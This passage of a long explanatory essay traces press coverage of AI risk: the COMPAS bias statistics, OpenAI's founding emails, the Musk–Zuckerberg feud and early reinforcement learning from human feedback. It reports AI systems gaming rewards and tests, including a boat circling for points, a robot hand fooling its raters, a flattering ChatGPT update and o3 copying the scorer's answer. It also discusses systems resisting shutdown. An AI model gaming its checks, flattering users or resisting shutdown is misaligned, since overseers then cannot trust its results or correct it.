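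ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014, matched them to criminal records, and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. They treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
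| False positives: rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| False negatives: rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Crawford wrote that both kinds of error were twice as likely for one group as for the other. She rounded up from ratios of 1.9 for false positives and 1.7 for false negatives, but the disparity is still large.

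Northpointe cited the last row in its reply. A higher-risk rating was correct about as often for Black defendants as for white ones, and the company argued that a test with this property could not be biased. Statisticians call a score calibrated when it means the same thing in practice for each group. Northpointe and ProPublica both reported accurate numbers.

For example, a score could be calibrated for two groups of 100 people, so that in both groups 60 percent of those rated higher risk reoffend and 20 percent of those rated low risk do.

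In group A, 75 people get the higher-risk rating, and 45 of them reoffend. Of the 25 rated low risk, 5 reoffend. In total, 50 people reoffend and 50 don't. Of those who don't, 30 had the higher-risk rating, so the false-positive rate is 60 percent.

In group B, only 25 people are rated higher risk, and 15 of them reoffend. Of the 75 rated low risk, 15 reoffend. Of the 70 people who don't reoffend, only 10 were rated higher risk, a false-positive rate of 14 percent. The false-negative rates differ in the other direction, at 10 percent for A and 50 percent for B.

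The general rule follows from counting people in the same way. If p is the share of a group that reoffends (the base rate), v the share of higher-risk ratings that are correct, and m the false-negative rate, then:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same v and m but different p, their false-positive rates must differ unless the higher-risk ratings are never wrong.

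Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for scores of any kind. Their three conditions were calibration in each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. A score can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect, and it can come close only if one of those cases nearly holds. COMPAS was far from perfect, ranking the risks of two random defendants correctly about 64 percent of the time.

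Crawford had written that nobody knew why the predictions were so skewed, because the formula was secret. The proof, posted three months later, explains the skew without relying on the formula. With base rates of 51 and 39 percent, any imperfect score that was roughly calibrated would produce unequal errors, and so would a human judge with calibrated estimates. Publishing the formula would not have removed the disparity, but keeping it secret did stop defendants from checking or challenging their scores. Northpointe disclosed that education and employment were among its 137 questions but would not share its calculations, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*.

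The proof also doesn't show that courts should prefer calibration. In ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova described reinterpreting the Broward County scores so that they were wrong equally often for both groups. The predictions were then right 69 percent of the time for Black defendants and 59 percent for white ones, so the same rating no longer meant the same thing for both groups. Someone has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse. Broward County officials said they had changed nothing.

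The base rates are open to question, because ProPublica could count arrests but not crimes. O'Neil argued in mathbabe's *Recidivism risk algorithms are inherently discriminatory* (2017) that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods makes Black people more likely to be arrested for a given crime. If so, a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups overstates the risk of crime for Black defendants. This version of Crawford's data problem is harder to fix. A camera company can collect more photographs of dark-skinned people, but more arrest records would carry the same bias.

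### Did fear of the future distract from the present?

The COMPAS case does not show that worry about superintelligence had kept anyone from fixing the program, so Crawford's claim of distraction needs separate evidence. She repeated the claim for a scientific audience that October. *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use.

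One reply is that the two kinds of work overlap. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, watched that summer's White House meetings on AI. In *Transcript* (2016), a recorded interview, she recalled speakers who insisted on discussing only short-term issues and then brought up control, transparency and bias, which also matter for more advanced systems. Her guest, Dario Amodei, a safety researcher who had just moved from Google to OpenAI, traced his interest in safety partly to the same Google Photos error that Crawford had cited. He saw it as a case of a system that performs well on data like its training data but fails unpredictably on other data, a problem that becomes more dangerous as systems gain control of physical machines.

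*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from present AI can make other existential risks worse.

The overlap is clear for face recognition but much smaller for COMPAS. A more reliable program would reduce the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, but no safety technique can determine which one a court should prefer. Even when two fields share a problem, one of them can get most of the money.

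Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of existential risk draw public attention away from the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

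Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised those ratings by 0.18 points. People in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051) after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

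This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, but participants saw the headlines only once and could rate every danger highly. By 2024 they had also had years to hear about biased algorithms, which were news to many readers in 2016. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which is closer to what worried Crawford and Calo.

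*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) asks critics to show that talk of existential risk caused the neglect of those matters, not just coincided with it. The Times's reporting from 2016 makes that hard to show. The Stanford panel had deliberately excluded the singularity, the five companies were discussing jobs and transportation, and Markoff, in his article on Carnegie Mellon, described the idea of "Terminator" robots as far-fetched. Yet neither of Markoff's articles about these institutions mentions bias, so fear of superintelligence is a poor explanation for its absence.

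## How did it cover OpenAI and the Musk–Zuckerberg dispute?

Fear of superintelligence helped to create OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco. Markoff reported on its founding for the Times in December 2015, three months before AlphaGo's match in Seoul.

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity without needing to earn a financial return. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher, directed the research, and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. Backers including Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services had committed $1 billion, but the founders expected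 to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

### What the founders told each other

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of putting profit before its original purpose. The dispute made many of the founders' emails public, and they give a fuller picture of OpenAI's finances and purpose.

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion so that they would not sound "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever others didn't give, according to OpenAI's post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024). The press took the number at face value. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, wrote that technology giants had banded together "to invest $1 billion". The non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over twice that from everyone else, as Fortune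 (2024) reported from OpenAI's figures. Musk's lawsuit put his gifts at $44 million, which is consistent with OpenAI's figure.

The emails also show how much the founders wanted to beat Google. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Musk was more worried about DeepMind, which he said was causing him "extreme mental stress".

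Safety and rivalry were part of the same argument, that if somebody is going to build the technology anyway, careful people should build it first. In his email, Altman doesn't address the argument's weak point, which is that a new competitor may also make everyone else hurry, leaving less time for care.

Openness was partly a way to hire people. In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". This wasn't entirely secret, because Brockman told a Wired fact-checker two months later that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. The 2015 announcement was also more cautious than the version now on OpenAI's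 website. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced it on the day, with the founders wanting AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", and the current version omits the word "safely".

### Ten days in July 2017

In April 2016, Alex Thompson wrote from the Times on behalf of the columnist Maureen Dowd to ask Musk's staff how he responded to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, calling his fears "hysterical". Musk replied that no one company or person should control AI, and that this was why he had helped create OpenAI.

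The dispute became much more public the following summer. On July 15, 2017, Musk spoke to the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island, which WBUR's *Elon Musk* (2017) covered. When Nevada's governor asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs, Musk first raised a different danger, saying that people would not react until they saw robots "going down the street killing people", according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. Fortune (2017) reported that he called AI a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and a rare case in which governments had to regulate before the harm occurred. He wanted something like a federal AI agency, according to GeekWire.

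On Sunday, July 23, Zuckerberg was answering questions on a live broadcast from his backyard when a viewer asked about Musk's remarks. Zuckerberg said he didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called their attitude "pretty irresponsible" (Lui, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*). But he also said that people needed to be careful about what they built and how others would use it.

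Musk replied on Twitter on July 25 that he had talked to Zuckerberg about it and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited." Vanian (2017) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* that Zuckerberg posted that evening about an award-winning Facebook research paper.

Musk's best argument is that governments usually write safety rules after accidents, which works when each accident is small enough to learn from but fails if the first serious one is too large to recover from. He gave the example of an investment fund that tells an AI to maximise the value of its portfolio. The AI might buy shares in defence companies, bet against consumer companies and start a war. It could do this without hating people if its goal left out something its owners cared about.

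Zuckerberg's best argument was that delaying AI does harm. Anyone who argues against AI, he said, is arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis of the sick, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence*. If self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, each year of delay means more deaths. But Musk was asking for a regulator, not a ban on AI, and his own company sold cars with self-driving features. Zuckerberg's objection therefore works only against rules broad enough to slow those products down.

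They were also thinking about different time spans. Zuckerberg had said in 2016 that disaster from AI was far-fetched and much less likely than disaster from disease or violence. Musk thought disaster might come quickly. In a private email in February 2016, he guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. Nobody had built such a system by 2019. That doesn't refute a 10 percent forecast, but Musk's urgency depended on a much shorter timetable than most researchers expected.

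Musk's proposal was also hard to put into practice, because officials in 2017 couldn't inspect a superintelligence and any detailed rule for one would have been guesswork. By August 4, according to Korosec (2017) in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, he was making the more modest suggestion that governments should study AI. That is easier to defend, since officials who already understand the technology can act sooner if it becomes dangerous.

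Readers that summer did not know that Musk was reconsidering OpenAI's structure. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a post by OpenAI (2024), reproduces Brockman's notes of a meeting on July 13, two days before the governors' conference. According to the notes, Musk said a non-profit was right early on but "may not be the right one now". On July 21 he forwarded a Times article, *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030*, saying it was perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and suggested starting a for-profit company in 2018.

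In September, Musk asked for a structure in which he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected his control to shrink quickly. Sutskever and Brockman objected that it could leave him with absolute power over the most advanced AI. Musk ended the talks, stopped funding OpenAI until it committed to staying a non-profit, and left in February 2018. OpenAI selected these documents to defend itself in court, but Musk's emails are in his own words. They don't weaken his case for a regulator, which would have had authority over OpenAI as well, but they are hard to reconcile with what he had told the Times about one person controlling AI.

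### The boat that wouldn't finish the race

On August 13, the Times published *Teaching A.I. Systems to Behave Themselves* (Metz, 2017), which gave readers a much better way to judge Musk's investment fund example. The article described how OpenAI had trained a program to play Coast Runners, a boat-racing video game, and how researchers hoped to prevent what went wrong.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei had explained the experiment in a December 2016 OpenAI post, *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. A human player assumes the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. Through trial and error, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it still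 scored about 20 percent more than human players did on average.

The program had learned to do what its reward function rewarded. The researchers had wrongly assumed that a high score meant a good race. Lewis-Kraus had dismissed the paper-clip scenario in the Times magazine a week before this post appeared. The post described a neural network pursuing a badly chosen goal, though only in a boat-racing video game. To threaten humanity, a system would also need far greater abilities, access to the real world and some way to keep people from turning it off.

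Metz then introduced a possible remedy, developed by Amodei and Paul Christiano at OpenAI with researchers at DeepMind. The laboratories had not really worked together before. Their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), replaces the hand-written reward function with one that a second neural network learns from people's choices:

1. The program tries things out, at first almost randomly, and the researchers save short video clips of what it does.
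2. A person watches two clips, each a second or two long, and picks the one that looks closer to the desired behaviour.
3. The second network, called a reward predictor, learns to assign higher rewards to what people chose.
4. The program practises to earn more of the predicted reward. This produces new clips for people to compare, and the cycle repeats.

The predictor gives each moment in a clip a number. If the numbers for clip A add up to a and those for clip B add up to b, the estimated chance that a person will prefer A is:

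P(A preferred) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

With totals of 2 and 1, that chance is about 73 percent. If the person picks B, training shifts the predictor's numbers to raise B's total relative to A's. After many comparisons, the predictor can score behaviour that nobody has looked at.

Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. A good backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define with a formula. On a set of standard simulated-robot tasks, 700 comparisons produced results close to those from training on the true reward. Atari games took about 5,500 comparisons, with mixed results. The program never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

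The predictor could also fail. When the researchers stopped updating it during training on the table-tennis game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. In another OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It instead learned to move between the object and the camera, and the person comparing clips rewarded it because it appeared to be grasping the object.

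In the article, Metz called the work a notable step forward in AI safety research, and that judgement has held up well. The technique, which researchers now call reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard part of training chatbots. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT in 2022, with people ranking written answers instead of clips. Researchers also told Metz that a machine that learned to use a web browser might go on to understand language. Almost the reverse happened, as developers first trained models on enormous amounts of text and those models later learned to use browsers.

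Human feedback made chatbots far more useful but did not solve the problem of the boat. People like agreement, so a system that learns from their approval can learn to flatter them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and partly blamed an added reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings. Newer systems also learn from automatic tests, which they can cheat. In June 2025, the evaluator METR found that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to write a faster program, located the answer the scoring software had already calculated and returned that instead. As of 2026, developers have not found a reliable fix.

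### Etzioni's three rules

Oren Etzioni, who had polled AI scientists before AlphaGo's match, answered Musk in the opinion pages on September 1, 2017. His essay, *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, which the Kansas newspaper The Community Voice reprinted, calls Musk's view alarmist and accuses him of confusing science with science fiction. But Etzioni accepted that AI raised valid concerns about weapons, jobs and privacy, and he proposed three rules:

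- An AI system must obey all the laws that apply to the person operating it, so that "My A.I. did it" is no excuse.
- It must disclose that it isn't human.
- It must not keep or reveal confidential information without explicit approval from the source.

He wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI, such as driving, rather than AI as a field, which is close to the Stanford panel's position. The disclosure rule was the most immediately practical. California adopted a narrow version in 2018, for bots that mislead people to sell them something or influence their vote.

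Etzioni's first rule is a good way to make companies attend to harm they can foresee. It does less about the danger Musk described, because a court can hold an operator responsible only after the harm has happened. Etzioni did address that danger briefly by saying that any AI must have an "impregnable" off switch, but he didn't explain how to build one. A capable system pursuing a goal could have a reason to prevent a shutdown, since it can't reach the goal once someone has turned it off. Making systems that won't resist shutdown is a problem for AI safety research, so his proposal depends on some of the work that he thought science fiction had inspired.

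Etzioni's main argument against slowing down was that "nations like China will overtake us". This is a serious objection to one country stopping alone. It is weaker against an agreement that includes China, and it doesn't apply to precautions that take little time. Six weeks earlier, Musk had instead treated China's plans as a reason to change OpenAI.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who writes about the ethics of advanced AI, sent the Times a letter about Etzioni's third rule. The paper didn't print it, so he published it himself in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2017). He pointed out that people would have to let AI know all about them to get its full benefits, and that the same information would allow it to manipulate them. Requiring their permission to hold the information therefore doesn't protect them enough. They need control over its use, which they can have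 only if companies disclose what their systems are for and how they work. Etzioni's rule does have this gap, because someone can let a smart speaker remember a conversation without realising that the conversation will be used to choose advertisements.

### Looking back from June 2018

The Times returned to the dispute the next year in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018). The article revealed that Zuckerberg had invited Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto on November 19, 2014, to persuade Musk that he was wrong about AI. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, was there and recalled Musk telling the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

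Musk continued both to want AI that drives cars and to fear AI that outthinks people. In 2018 he scolded journalists for ignoring the deaths that self-driving cars could prevent, which was Zuckerberg's argument from the year before. The two positions are compatible, but neither man had said much in public about the difference between these kinds of AI.

Metz also obtained a recording of a debate at a private Amazon conference in March 2018. Etzioni, speaking from the audience, said that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers. Among AI scientists, he said, the idea that it was time to start worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument".

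The evidence doesn't support him. Nearly half of the respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey wanted safety research to get a higher priority, which is too many to call a fringe, even if they didn't all share Musk's alarm. The same Times article reports that the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI thought the kind of learning behind AlphaGo could lead to superintelligence. At a January 2017 meeting in Asilomar, organisers asked a nine-person panel whether superintelligence was possible, and everyone said yes except Musk, who said no as a joke.

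Metz concluded that technology leaders and scientists who mocked Musk "seem to be moving toward his point of view", but his evidence doesn't fully support this. He cited Google researchers studying how to fool image-recognition systems, warnings about realistic fake videos, and the safety groups at DeepMind and OpenAI. The first two are problems with limited systems that people misuse or trust too much. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, so its safety group doesn't show that his critics had changed their minds. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind still thought both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were extreme, and wanted researchers to use the calm years to prepare. A fairer conclusion would have been that more people were taking the unintended effects of AI seriously, partly because of Facebook's troubles over privacy and misinformation.

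Hassabis's position is a good reason not to treat two moguls as representing the whole debate. The print headline was "Moguls and Killer Robots". The feud made a difficult subject readable, and the article quotes plenty of researchers, but it organizes their views around an optimist and a pessimist who were not researchers. That leaves little space for the view that the danger is distant but still worth working on now, and even less for Crawford's argument that companies like Musk's and Zuckerberg's were already doing harm.

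Both men now run companies trying to build superintelligence. Musk founded OpenAI's competitor xAI in 2023. In May 2026 a jury rejected his lawsuit against OpenAI (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jurors found that he had sued too late, so they didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. In his testimony, he warned again that AI could kill everyone. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta, formerly Facebook, wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. He remained an optimist but added that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.
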